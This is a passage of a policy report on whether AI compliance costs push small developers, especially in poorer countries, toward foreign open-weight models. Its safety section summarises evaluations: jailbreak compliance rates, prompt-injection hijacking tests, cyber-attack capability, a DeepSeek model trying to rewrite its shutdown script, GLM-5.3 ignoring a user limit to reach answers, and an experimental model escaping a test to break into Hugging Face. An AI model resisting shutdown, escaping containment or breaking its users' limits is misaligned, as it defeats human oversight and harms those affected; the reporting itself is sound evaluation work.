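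| Nigeria | National strategy, and a bill before parliament in January 2026 | General data-protection law |
| Kenya | National strategy since March 2025 | General data-protection law |

### What Vietnam requires

Much of Vietnam's law comes from the EU AI Act, according to *New Law on Artificial Intelligence Takes Effect on 1 March 2026*, a briefing by the law firm Rajah & Tann Asia. The law covers anyone who sells an AI system under their own name, whoever built it, according to the official translation in VGP's *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The seller must sort the system into one of three risk levels before launch. The medium level covers systems that could leave people unaware they are dealing with a machine. The 12-person chatbot start-up from the earlier example would probably fall into this level, so before selling in Hanoi it would have to write a classification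 dossier and notify the Ministry of Science and Technology, neither of which the EU requires.

High-risk systems must also pass a conformity assessment, which the seller can often do itself. A government decree lists 46 such systems, according to Vietnam News' *Government releases list of 'high-risk' AI systems* (2026). The articles on classification, transparency and conformity assessment do not exempt small firms. Systems in use before March 2026 have until March 2027 to comply, or September 2027 in health, education and finance, which means many firms haven't yet had to do the work.

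Vietnam does offer small firms help. Selected projects can join a test programme with lighter requirements, and start-ups and small firms can get computing vouchers, according to Vietnam Investment Review's *Vietnam's first AI Law to take effect from March 2026*. The vouchers don't cover compliance paperwork, and if firms can spend them only on servers and not on access to closed models, they make downloaded models cheaper to run and so encourage the switch that critics of AI rules fear.

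The duties barely depend on which model a firm uses. A firm that fine-tunes a model counts as a developer as well as a provider, and the law has no exemption like the EU's one-third compute threshold. But the two roles carry nearly the same duties when something goes wrong, so a firm that already sells the product takes on few extra duties by fine-tuning. The law requires machine-readable marks on generated sound, images and video but not text, so firms that generate only text avoid one of the few extra costs that open-weight models carry in Europe.

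One provision does favour open weights. Article 16, printed in Vietnam News' *Law on Artificial Intelligence (Part 2)* (2026), requires important AI systems in essential sectors to run on national AI infrastructure if the prime minister has listed them. A closed model hosted only abroad can't meet that condition unless its maker agrees to install it in Vietnam, whereas anyone can install an open-weight model there. The provision would push a hospital supplier to open weights even if the paperwork were cheap. The same article commits the state to building Vietnamese-language models and offering them to start-ups, so the replacement need not be foreign.

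### Brazil and India have not decided

Brazil's AI bill would create costs much like Europe's. The lower house's summary, Câmara dos Deputados' *Projeto de Lei sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil*, lists impact assessments, documentation, testing and human oversight for high-risk systems, and a compulsory preliminary risk assessment for all generative AI. A Brazilian trade association told Congress that the bill would severely hinder small firms and start-ups, according to E-Commerce Update's *Artificial Intelligence regulation project should harm SMEs and startups, according to ABIACOM*. The treatment of small firms is contested, and Barbosa (2026), a law student, proposes tying it to the creation of formal jobs in *Tratamento diferenciado para micro e pequenas empresas e startups no PL 2.338/2023*.

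None of this is binding yet. In October the lower house was still debating the bill with 37 other proposals attached (Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026)). The columnist Leitão blames the delay on deputies allied with the large technology platforms (*Após agro, Bíblia e bala, Congresso ganha a bancada das big techs* (2026)). A separate bill on consumers' rights, including human review of automated decisions, passed a committee in June (TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026)). Companies' immediate AI duties in 2026 came from the electoral court's strict rules for that year's campaign (Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026)).

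Even if the bill passes, small firms may have little reason to obey it at first. *Brazil's AI Act*, a comparison with the European rules by the law firm Barbieri Advogados, puts the maximum fine at 50 million reais or 2 per cent of Brazilian revenue. If the percentage limits a small firm's fine, a start-up with revenue of 2 million reais risks 40,000 reais. If its chance of being caught were 5 per cent, the expected fine would be 2,000 reais, less than almost any compliance work would cost. The law firm also suggests that meaningful enforcement may not begin until 2030 or later, because Brazil's data-protection law took five years to produce its first notable sanction. The start-up would probably keep its model and not do the compliance work.

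India deliberately chose voluntary rules. Amal Mohanty, a lead author of its 2025 guidelines, told the German broadcaster DW that, unlike the EU's approach, "ours favors self-regulation and voluntary measures". India's first binding duties specific to AI took effect on 20 February 2026. They cover realistic synthetic media and apply only to intermediaries, which are services that carry or process other people's content, according to CMS's *AI laws and regulation in India*. A start-up that lets users generate and share images might count as an intermediary, but a firm selling accounting software wouldn't.

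This may change. On 23 October 2026 India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said that AI's risks now warranted a law (EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026)). He had promised a consultation paper within a month of 8 October, but by 6 December the ministry had not published it, citing developments in advanced models (Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026)). Pattanaik (2026), in *From Guidelines to Law*, wants the law to borrow the EU's risk levels while learning from Europe's mistakes. If India follows this approach, the cost estimates for European firms would become relevant to far more start-ups than Europe has.

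In Kenya and Nigeria, the rules that affect an ordinary AI start-up mostly concern personal data. Kenya excuses firms with fewer than ten staff and a turnover below 5 million shillings from registering with the data-protection office, except in sensitive lines of business. Both countries attach conditions to sending personal data abroad, which gives a firm some reason to run a model locally, as privacy rules do for European hospitals. A pending Nigerian bill would add fines of up to 10 million naira or 2 per cent of Nigerian revenue for AI providers.

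### How rules made elsewhere could reach them

A firm in a country with no AI law can still have to comply with a foreign one. Suppose a start-up in Nairobi sells software that ranks job applicants, and three of its customers are Dutch. From December 2027, any new product it sells them will have to meet the EU's high-risk requirements, and the start-up will need a representative in the EU. The 2021 study for the European Commission put the cost of maintaining a quality system at €71,400 a year and the work on the product at another €29,277. If the Dutch customers pay €15,000 each, the €45,000 they bring in doesn't cover those costs, so the start-up drops them.

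Changing models wouldn't save those contracts, because even if it removed the whole €29,277, the quality system alone would cost more than the customers pay. Lower Kenyan wages would reduce the cost of staff time, but not the fees of European lawyers and representatives. The start-up would most likely lose the export sales and keep selling the same product, on the same model, to its Kenyan customers. As in Europe, buyers who ask for evidence about the model would favour a well-documented one. These are all inferences from how the law works, since the duties haven't begun.

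Access restrictions create this pressure more directly. The American order of June 2026 barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, which affected developers in Nairobi and São Paulo. OpenAI and Anthropic also don't sell to countries under heavy American sanctions. For a developer in Iran or Cuba, an open-weight model may be the only capable one available, though AI safety rules are not the cause.

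A model maker might also leave a small country because the rules there cost a fixed amount to follow. If serving a country costs €200,000 a year in local representation and legal work, and each business customer brings in €50 a year after other costs, the maker needs 4,000 customers to break even. It would stay in Brazil but might leave Paraguay. The maker of an open-weight model can publish the weights once and ignore the country. A fixed cost on suppliers could therefore push every developer in a small country towards open weights, even if local developers had no paperwork themselves.

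There are hints that this could happen. Foreign sellers of high-risk systems in Vietnam need a legal contact point there, and a local office or representative if the system requires outside certification. In Brazil, Meta suspended its generative AI features for several weeks in 2024 after the data-protection authority stopped it from training on users' posts. But those were consumer features, Brazil is a large market, and Meta restored them. Meanwhile, the big American companies have been expanding into poorer countries. OpenAI launched a cheaper ChatGPT subscription in India in August 2025, priced in rupees and payable through the country's instant-payment system, and later made it free there for a year. It has since sold similar plans in many other countries.

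### Price, payment, chips and language

A developer at a Lagos start-up has reasons unrelated to regulation to prefer an open-weight model. Model makers mostly bill developers in dollars. The naira fell from about 460 to the dollar in early 2023 to about 1,500 in 2025, so the same $200 monthly bill rose from about 92,000 to 300,000 naira. Some of the start-up's customers pay in naira, and it can't triple their prices.

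Developers in poorer countries can have trouble paying for a model even when they can afford it. From 2022 several Nigerian banks capped foreign spending on naira cards at as little as $20 a month, and some stopped it altogether, before easing the limits in 2025. A developer under such a cap can't rent a closed model for serious use, or an open-weight model from an American host, because both require the same card. The only ways around the problem are to download a model or use a free service.

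Developers also pay more to work in some local languages, because model makers charge by the token and their software splits those languages into far more tokens than English. Petrov and colleagues found in 2023 that the same text could need up to 15 times as many tokens in one language as in another. A customer-service assistant working in a language that needs three times as many tokens as English costs three times as much for the same conversations. Newer models have narrowed the difference, but a firm that fine-tunes its own model can also adapt it to the language.

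Developers need a machine to run a downloaded model, and this is where poorer countries are worst off. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins counted 39 countries with public cloud regions in 2024, of which 30 offered the specialised chips that AI needs. Gomes reports that China and the United States together had 49 of the regions with such chips, and the rest of the world had 52. A 2025 Oxford count, which used a somewhat different definition, found AI data centres in 32 countries, so little seems to have changed in a year.

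Scarce computing pushes developers towards small open-weight models, but not towards the giant Chinese ones. Compressed to half a byte per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters takes up about 4 gigabytes and runs on a good laptop. One with 32 billion takes 16 gigabytes, which a workstation can handle. One with a trillion takes 500 gigabytes and needs a rack of chips that most African countries barely have, so a start-up in Kampala would have to rent it from abroad, just as it rents Claude or GPT. Poor connections also favour small models, which keep working on a local machine when the line is down. The International Telecommunication Union estimates that only 38 per cent of Africans used the internet in 2024.

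The price of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. Gomes argues that falling prices won't solve the problem, because cheap access doesn't let a country train or adapt its own models and leaves its data flowing through foreign companies. That is a fair point about independence, but for a small developer who just wants a working product, the price drop removes much of the pressure to leave a closed model, at least for simple tasks.

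### How much do they use Chinese models?

In January 2026, Microsoft's AI Economy Institute estimated DeepSeek use by country. DeepSeek dominated in China and had large shares in Belarus, Cuba, Russia, Iran and Syria, where American services are restricted or absent. In Africa, use was two to four times as high as in other regions. Microsoft credited the free chatbot, which needs no credit card, the open licence, and promotion through partners such as Huawei, which builds much of Africa's network equipment.

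These reasons fit the ordinary pressures far better than they fit compliance costs. The figures are also weak evidence about developers. Microsoft estimated use from data on its own products, adjusted for each country's devices and internet access, and mainly counted people using DeepSeek's service, who may be students getting help with essays. A start-up running a downloaded Qwen model on its own server probably isn't counted. Microsoft also sells access to American models, so it has a commercial interest in the warning.

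No comparable evidence covers developers in South-East Asia, Latin America or India. PIB, the Indian government's press office, reports that nearly 90 per cent of the country's start-ups use AI in some form, but does not break this down by model. China is courting these markets. *As US ups stakes on AI, can China win over the world* (Lim and Wen, 2026, Straits Times) reports that President Xi Jinping promised to support open-source models and described AI as an "international public good" at a Shanghai conference in July 2026. The conference opened with a new open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, and launched a China-led international body for AI cooperation.

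National and local-language models offer better evidence of why developers choose a base, because their makers publish what they built on.

AI Singapore, a state-funded programme, makes the SEA-LION models for South-East Asian languages. It trained the first ones from scratch, then built on Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, and in November 2025 released a version built on Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. AI Singapore and Alibaba gave technical reasons for using Qwen3: it had learned from text in 119 languages and dialects, its way of splitting text suits scripts such as Thai and Burmese, and the finished model runs on a laptop with 32 gigabytes of memory. AI Singapore had released a Gemma version of the same generation only three months earlier, although news reports described the Qwen release as dropping the American models. Singapore is rich and has no general AI law, so SEA-LION is mostly useful as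 evidence of how language affects the choice of model.

In Uganda, the non-profit Sunbird AI built its Sunflower models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, on Qwen 3. It wanted to cover the country's many languages, most of which big companies neglect because few people speak them. Qwen's permissive licence and choice of sizes probably helped. Nigeria's government instead used Meta's Llama 3 as the base for N-ATLaS, its model for Yoruba, Hausa, Igbo and Nigerian-accented English.

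Latam-GPT, which Chile's national AI centre and partners across Latin America launched in February 2026, also builds on Llama. Its budget was about $550,000, mostly from the centre and a regional development bank. With that budget, the developers could only get a large model by starting from somebody else's weights.

Two of these four projects used a Chinese base for at least one model, and two used an American one. They chose based on language, size and cost. All four needed weights they could alter, so closed models were never a serious option, and their choices are not evidence of whether compliance costs push developers away from closed models.

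### Does restricting access move use out of sight?

Gomes makes the most developed argument about poorer countries, though it is about restriction and hardly about compliance cost. It goes roughly like this:

1. Governments restrict access to open-weight models without offering a supervised alternative.
2. People still want AI, so they turn to informal tools, foreign clouds and suppliers outside Western rules.
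3. Use therefore moves from places where somebody can partly audit it to places where almost nobody can.
4. The risks move with it instead of shrinking.

The first step is mostly hypothetical so far. The 2026 restrictions concerned closed American models. In July, American start-ups lobbied against a ban on Chinese open-weight models. That ban would have bound American firms, but a developer in Accra could have kept downloading the models from a Chinese site.

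Gomes supports the second step with evidence from similar cases. American prosecutors broke up a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. In a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69 per cent suspected or had evidence that employees were using forbidden public AI tools. Both cases show that people get around bans. At roughly $30,000 each, however, the smuggled chips would number about 5,000, while the largest AI data centres hold more than 100,000, so export controls may still have kept most buyers out. The Gartner figure includes mere suspicion, and most of the forbidden tools were presumably closed chatbots such as ChatGPT, not unvetted open-weight models.

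Gomes also points to the growth of Hugging Face to more than two million models, and to free programs such as Ollama and LM Studio that run them on home computers. These show that people could easily move to unsupervised use, but not that restrictions made them do so, because the growth happened while nearly all of those models were legal to download. The American restrictions of June 2026 came closer to testing whether restrictions have this effect, but most of the swing to Chinese models on OpenRouter had happened before they began.

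The third step depends on who does the auditing. When a Nigerian start-up rents Claude, Anthropic can see how it uses the model, but a regulator in Abuja cannot. If the start-up moves to a hosted open-weight model, the host can monitor its use instead. Outside oversight nearly disappears only when the firm downloads the weights and runs the model itself, which scarce chips make hard for anything but small models. Either way, the companies that lose visibility are mostly in rich countries.

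The last step is the weakest, because a restriction can push some use out of sight without moving all the risk there. The earlier formula for how much switching can occur before a rule stops reducing harm applies here too, but Gomes gives no figures for either side of the trade-off.

Gomes expects governments to be able to monitor more AI use if they combine restrictions with monitored cloud services and subsidised access, although some people would still evade the restrictions. There is no direct evidence for this yet. Vietnam may provide some, since its law promises start-ups computing power, test facilities and Vietnamese-language models on state-run infrastructure. If the service is slow or the models are poor, start-ups there will have good reason to download Qwen instead, which no law currently prevents.

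## Are the foreign open-weight models less safe, and are they unvetted?

A start-up in Hanoi that downloads Qwen makes its product less safe only if Qwen is worse in use than the model it replaces. People who argue that AI rules backfire usually assume that it is, citing "weaker safeguards". This can mean that the model refuses fewer harmful requests, is capable of more dangerous things, runs without anyone filtering or monitoring it, or writes code with more security holes. Chinese models do badly on some of these points and fairly well on others, and some of the weaknesses come from open weights rather than Chinese origin.

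### Who tests the models, and how capable are they?

Most of the public tests come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, the US Commerce Department's standards agency. CAISI has evaluated models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai. The evaluations listed by NIST don't include Qwen, which developers modify far more than any other Chinese model family.

CAISI isn't a neutral judge. It is part of the Commerce Department, which sent the June 2026 order that cut foreigners off from two Anthropic models. President Trump's July 2025 AI Action Plan called for CAISI to check Chinese models for Communist Party talking points. When CAISI announced its first results on DeepSeek in 2025, it presented DeepSeek's shortcomings as risks to American national security as well as to users.

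Other testers have since reached similar results on hacking ability, the area where the evidence is best. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model, released in June, hacked about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), reports the same match on the institute's own set of 70 short hacking tasks. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* rates a newer Z.ai model, GLM-5.3, using a separate index of hacking ability from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Britain works closely with CAISI, so the UK AISI result is only partly independent confirmation, but Epoch AI isn't a government body.

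| Open-weight model | Tester | Gap to the best closed models |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | About 8 months, all abilities |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI | 5 months on short hacking tasks, at least 7 on a long simulated attack |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | About 6 months on all abilities, 4 on hacking |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI | 4 months on short hacking tasks, up to 7 on long attacks |
| GLM-5.3 | Barry | 6 to 7 months on hacking |

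For most of 2025, UK AISI measured a gap of 6 to 10 months. In November 2025, CAISI found Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking only modestly better than DeepSeek's previous model.

UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested its successor, Kimi K3, and published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) four days before Moonshot's promised deadline for releasing the weights. One test used 41 recent flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent for progress towards a working attack, against 24 per cent for GLM-5.2, but it never reached the most serious outcome, running its own code on the target. The best closed models did so on 20 of the 41 flaws on average. Another test simulated a break-in to a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 and the best American models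 reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The simulated network had no defenders, so it was easier to attack than most real ones.

Z.ai then closed much of that distance with GLM-5.3, released in August. Its model card, *GLM-5.3*, says that the model's hacking ability grew faster than the company expected during further training of the same base model, and more than doubled on tests of exploiting flaws. Japan's AI Safety Institute also found that this ability had more than doubled, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026). In one test, GLM-5.3 built working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, according to Blanco's *GLM-5.3* (2026). Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview from general sale because of its hacking ability.

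The closed models are still more dangerous in raw ability. But testers switched off the American models' external filters for these comparisons to measure the models' full abilities, and paying customers get them with the filters on. A firm that switches from GPT-5.5 to Kimi K3 gets a model that is less capable at hacking but has fewer restrictions.

### How often do they refuse?

In 2025 DeepSeek's models were much easier to misuse than American ones. CAISI compared three of them with GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Opus 4 and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss. When the testers used a common jailbreak (a prompt written to get round refusals), DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, while the American models complied with 8 per cent. The 8 per cent figure pools the American models, so it doesn't show how gpt-oss did by itself.

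GLM-5.2 did better a year later. CAISI gave it 30 requests for help with hacking, each with a clearly stated criminal purpose, then repeated them using whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best. It refused most of them both times. But it never refused when CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved building an attack step by step but stated no bad purpose. It answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than American models, though less often than the other Chinese models tested. The graders scored how fully a model answered and didn't check whether the answers were correct.

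CAISI ran the American models with their makers' filters on and the Chinese ones without filters on its own servers. A firm that hosts a model itself would face the same difference, so the comparison is fair for such a firm. But it can't show how much of the gap comes from Z.ai training its model less strictly and how much comes from the American companies' filters.

The newest models still help with hacking. In the joint British and American tests, Kimi K3's safeguards never stopped it from attempting an attack. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that the security firm Irregular gave GLM-5.3 thirteen attack scenarios based on real incidents. The model refused none and completed three at least once. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), who work for Anthropic, report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*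 that they got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated attempts and never got past those of Anthropic's own model, Claude.

Fewer refusals can also be useful. In the summer of 2026, an experimental OpenAI model escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face. Hall reports in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* that American models refused to analyse some of the malicious code because of their safety restrictions, so Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model in its investigation.

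### What surrounds the model when a small firm runs it?

The filters that makers and hosts put around a model make a measurable difference. Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, tested whether a DeepSeek model would try to rewrite the script that shuts it down. The model tried to in 40 per cent of tests without the provider's filters and 12 per cent with them, according to *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

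Z.ai described three protections for GLM-5.3: screening of risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to refuse malicious tasks. Only the refusal training comes with the downloaded weights. According to eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI*, a firm that runs the model itself has to provide access controls, logging, monitoring and testing. A seven-person start-up may do none of this. The same would be true if it ran gpt-oss or Google's Gemma. Anyone can remove the trained-in safeguards from any open-weight model.

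For most small firms the bigger worry is probably hijacking, in which a stranger hides instructions in an email or document that the firm's assistant reads. To test for this, CAISI planted 31 known attacks in the emails, calendar events and documents of a simulated office and recorded whether the model carried out the attacker's task. In 2025, assistants running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow the attacker's instructions as those running on leading American models. None of the 31 attacks worked on GLM-5.2. When CAISI used software to search for new attacks tailored to each model, GLM-5.2 withstood more rounds than the other open-weight models tested, but fewer than the closed American ones.

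A model may also disobey its user. Irregular told GLM-5.3 not to reproduce code from memory while it was looking for flaws, but the model repeatedly did so to reach correct answers. Irregular had seen closed models draw on memorised code too, but in tests that allowed it. Irregular advises companies to check how reliably a model keeps to its limits before giving it more freedom.

### Does it write less secure code?

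The best evidence is from 2025. The security company Veracode tested more than 100 models from many countries and found known types of security flaw in 45 per cent of the code they wrote. Another security company, CrowdStrike, found flaws in 19 per cent of the code that DeepSeek's R1 wrote, which it considered a respectable result. The share rose to 27 per cent when the request mentioned that the customer was in Tibet. CrowdStrike didn't think DeepSeek had intended this. One possible explanation is that training a model to follow the Chinese Communist Party's line on sensitive topics also makes it worse at other tasks that mention them.

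The two companies used different tasks, so these figures don't show that DeepSeek writes safer code than average. No comparable test of Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3 seems to exist. A start-up that uses either for programming would need to review the code, as it should with any model.

### Is the problem China or open weights?

Open-weight models come without outside filters and cannot be recalled, wherever their maker is based. Origin could still matter if Chinese companies trained their models less carefully or tested them less.

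In *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (2025), Cisco's researchers tried to wear down the safeguards of eight open-weight models over several turns of conversation. They succeeded in about 26 per cent of attempts with a version of Google's Gemma and 93 per cent with Large 2, from the French company Mistral. The Chinese models, from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai, fell between these two Western ones. Cisco attributed the differences mostly to how much each developer prioritised safety over ability. This is the best reason to doubt that a French open-weight model is a safer choice than a Chinese one, though the models are now old and the Gemma version was tiny.

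The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter AI rules, grades companies on their safety practices. In its December 2025 index, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The Chinese companies Z.ai and DeepSeek received a D, as did the American companies xAI and Meta, and Alibaba received a D−. By these grades, a firm that switches from OpenAI to one of these Chinese suppliers moves to a company with worse safety practices, but switching from Meta's Llama to Alibaba's Qwen makes little difference.

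Chinese companies disclose very little about safety testing. The research firm SemiAnalysis found published safety results for 31 (3.6 per cent) of the 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies had released since 2021, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Only nine of the models had published results by the day of launch. The companies may have run tests without publishing the results. The figure has no Western counterpart, and a count of releases gives a minor update as much weight as a flagship model.

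For a small developer, the practical difference between Chinese and Western models may be size, since the largest and most capable open-weight models are nearly all Chinese. That is also why the dangerous results above come from Chinese models. A less capable Western model with equally weak refusals would be less useful to a criminal.

### What vetting do Chinese models get?

By the earlier definition, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 are at least partly vetted, mostly by foreign governments and mostly for hacking ability. The hundreds of smaller models that developers download most often usually haven't been vetted. Many are also too weak to help a criminal much.

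China has its own checks, but they cover different things. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China have had to assess any service that could influence public opinion and file it with the internet regulator. The technical standard for this assessment lists 31 risks, including threats to state power, discrimination, and infringement of copyright or privacy. The company must write at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 per cent of the model's answers to a sample of 1,000 or more must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5 per cent of those it should answer.

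The standard doesn't require testing whether a model can build a cyberattack or help make a weapon. It also applies to the service, so keyword filters around the model can help it pass, but downloaded weights don't include those filters. A company that only publishes weights and offers nothing to the Chinese public doesn't have to file. The big developers generally run a chatbot in China, so their main models go through the process.

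*Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) describes China's rules for hosted services as unusually well developed, particularly on political censorship. It also notes that developers build some political discipline into the weights. A Berlin start-up that downloads such a model may therefore get refusals on Chinese politics that its customers don't want, without any assurance that the model will refuse to help with hacking.

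### Will China limit open releases?

Observers have predicted since early 2025 that Beijing would stop companies from publishing their best weights. At the Shanghai conference in July 2026, President Xi Jinping supported open source, but he then said that AI must stay secure and controllable, and he ended by calling for better measures against losing control of it. Webster thinks the speech didn't settle the matter, and that the government wants both openness and control but hasn't decided how to balance them.

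He doubts that fear of dissidents will lead to a ban, since the state already watches what its citizens do online and the strongest models need hardware worth millions of dollars. He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests are a more likely reason. Mark Witzke, who studies US–China technology policy at the University of California San Diego, told Shen (2026) of the South China Morning Post that China, like the United States, might judge such models too dangerous to release. Meinhardt and colleagues warned in 2025 that state support for open models might not last.

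The companies have begun to restrain themselves. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). A Concordia AI researcher quoted in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) believed this was the first time a Chinese lab had publicly delayed an open release for safety. The autumn test results suggest that two weeks wasn't enough.

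DeepSeek went further on 3 December with the risk policy mentioned earlier. Under the policy, DeepSeek will compare each new model with the strongest open model and the leading closed ones in each of four risk areas. If a model is weaker than the best open one in an area, DeepSeek can release it under normal procedures. If it matches or beats the best open model, DeepSeek must reduce the risks, test it without outside filters, consider a staged release and get approval from an ethics committee of at least seven people. If it reaches the level of the best closed models, DeepSeek can publish the weights only if its analysis shows a margin below a danger line.

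The reasoning is that a model weaker than one already available for download gives criminals little they don't have. But once a competitor publishes something stronger, DeepSeek can use its normal procedures to release a model that would have needed the committee's approval a month earlier. The policy relies on expert judgement rather than numerical limits, and DeepSeek doesn't promise to publish its full analysis for the most capable models. A small developer would get a statement in the model's documentation, which is more than it usually gets now but still might not satisfy a European regulator.

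### How much risk does a small firm add by switching?

Nearly all the alarming results concern hacking and biology, and criminals can download GLM-5.3 whether or not a start-up uses it. The added risk from a start-up using it therefore falls mainly on the start-up's own users and data, and its size depends on what the product does.

| Use | Main danger after switching | Likely added risk |
|---|---|---|
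| Translation, drafting letters | Political slant, mistakes | Close to nothing |
| Customer support that only answers questions | Offensive or harmful replies | Small, if the firm filters the answers |
| Customer support that can issue refunds or read accounts | Hijacking | Small to large, depending on the model |
| Coding with human review | Security flaws that the reviewer misses | Small |
| Coding agent with access to live systems | Hijacking, ignoring limits | Potentially large |

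These are judgements, because nobody has measured incidents at firms that switched. The third row shows how much the answer can vary. Suppose a shop's AI assistant receives ten hijacking attempts a month, and one in a hundred succeeds against a closed model, which is 1.2 a year. A model 12 times as easy to hijack, like the DeepSeek model CAISI tested in 2025, would allow 14.4 a year, so switching would add 13.2. If a newer model is only twice as easy to hijack, switching would add 1.2.

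If a safety rule halves the attacks on products that stay with the closed model, it prevents 0.6 attacks a year per product. By the earlier break-even formula, the rule would start to do net harm once about 4 per cent of products moved to the worse model, but only once 33 per cent moved to the better one. The same rule could therefore do net harm in 2025 and net good in 2026 just because Z.ai trains its models better than DeepSeek used to. The shop can also reduce the damage itself, for instance by requiring a person to approve refunds over €50. Avijit Ghosh, a policy researcher at Hugging Face, told Hall that safety increasingly depends on the whole system around a model, including what it has permission to do.

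People who worry about the shift can fairly reply that small firms are the least likely to set such limits, and that a firm with no security staff has nobody to watch for attacks as a closed model's maker does. The tests also leave out much of what could hurt ordinary users. None of CAISI's safeguard tests covers bad medical advice or replies to a customer who is thinking about suicide, and a small firm would probably not notice a difference in these areas until something went wrong. UK AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its hacking results.

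Nathan Lambert, a researcher who tracks open models, wrote on 6 October that more than a month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it (Blanco). Sceptics can argue that if the strongest open model has caused no known disaster in criminals' hands, a start-up's booking assistant is unlikely to cause one. The lack of attributed attacks is some evidence for this, but a month is short, and investigators may be unable to tell which model an attacker ran on private machines. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* argues that an older DeepSeek model was probably too weak to be dangerous, but that its maker should still have tested it before an irreversible release.

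Switching probably adds little risk for a typical small developer that picks a recent model, rents it from a host outside China that filters it, and gives it few permissions. The added risk could be many times larger for a firm that runs an old model unfiltered and lets it act on customers' accounts. Compliance costs would push a firm towards the riskier setup only if the firm was trying to avoid the cost of those precautions.

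## Which policy designs avoid the effect?

The AI laws in force in December 2026 give small developers very little reason to change models. Design therefore matters mostly for the European product duties that begin in December 2027 and for rules that legislators have yet to write. A good design keeps the cost gap small and also keeps the reduction in risk that justified the rule. (Repealing the rule would close the gap perfectly.)

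The letter-drafting start-up can serve as a test case. Complying costs it €100,000 a year with the safeguarded model A and €20,000 with the foreign open-weight model B, but each unit earns 40 cents more with A. Firms like it that sell between about 33,000 and 200,000 units a year therefore move to B. Smaller ones close because they lose money with either model.

### Exempting small firms

An exemption removes the cost gap for the firms it covers. It also gives up the reduction in risk at those firms, but total risk can still fall by more than it would if the rule bound everyone. Suppose again that 60 firms sell 100,000 units each and 40 sell a million each. A rule removes 2 points of risk for every million units that stay on model A and adds 6 for every million that move to B. If the rule binds everyone and only the small firms move, it removes 80 points at the large firms and adds 36 at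 the small ones, for a net reduction of 44. If it exempts the small firms, they stay on A, their risk doesn't change, and the net reduction is 80. Binding the small firms would be better only if more than three quarters of them complied and stayed on A.

Legislators have mostly used training computation to decide which models to regulate, because it is expensive to buy and fairly easy to estimate. Training a model with 10²⁶ FLOP cost roughly $100 million in 2023, according to *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, a paper from the Institute for Law and AI. Computing keeps getting cheaper, so a fixed threshold reaches smaller companies every year. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, therefore applied to models that used more than 10²⁶ FLOP and cost more than $100 million to train.

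Appenzeller and Perault (2025), in *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds*, argue that neither measure separates small companies from large ones, because developers now build models out of each other's work. One of DeepSeek's models combines a base model from Meta with training data that another DeepSeek model generated. Appenzeller and Perault put the final training step at under $1,000 and all the research behind it at close to $1 billion, so a cost threshold could exempt the model or cover it, depending on what the regulator counts. They prefer a revenue threshold, because a company with enough revenue can pay lawyers and auditors.

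Regulators have since avoided much of the counting problem by looking mainly at the computation a company itself uses. Revenue is still the better guide to who can pay, but the choice of cut-off matters a great deal. Appenzeller and Perault mention a federal bill about online platforms with a cut-off of $550 billion and a Texas proposal with one of $100 billion. Either would have exempted OpenAI, which took in roughly $13 billion in 2025. They consider Colorado's proposed cut-off of $5 million too low. By the 2021 estimates for the EU, a firm with €5 million in revenue would spend about 2 per cent of it each year on a quality system and the paperwork for one high-risk product, while a firm with €500,000 would spend 20 per cent. A cut-off of a few million therefore seems about right for product rules, and much higher ones make sense only for rules about advanced models.

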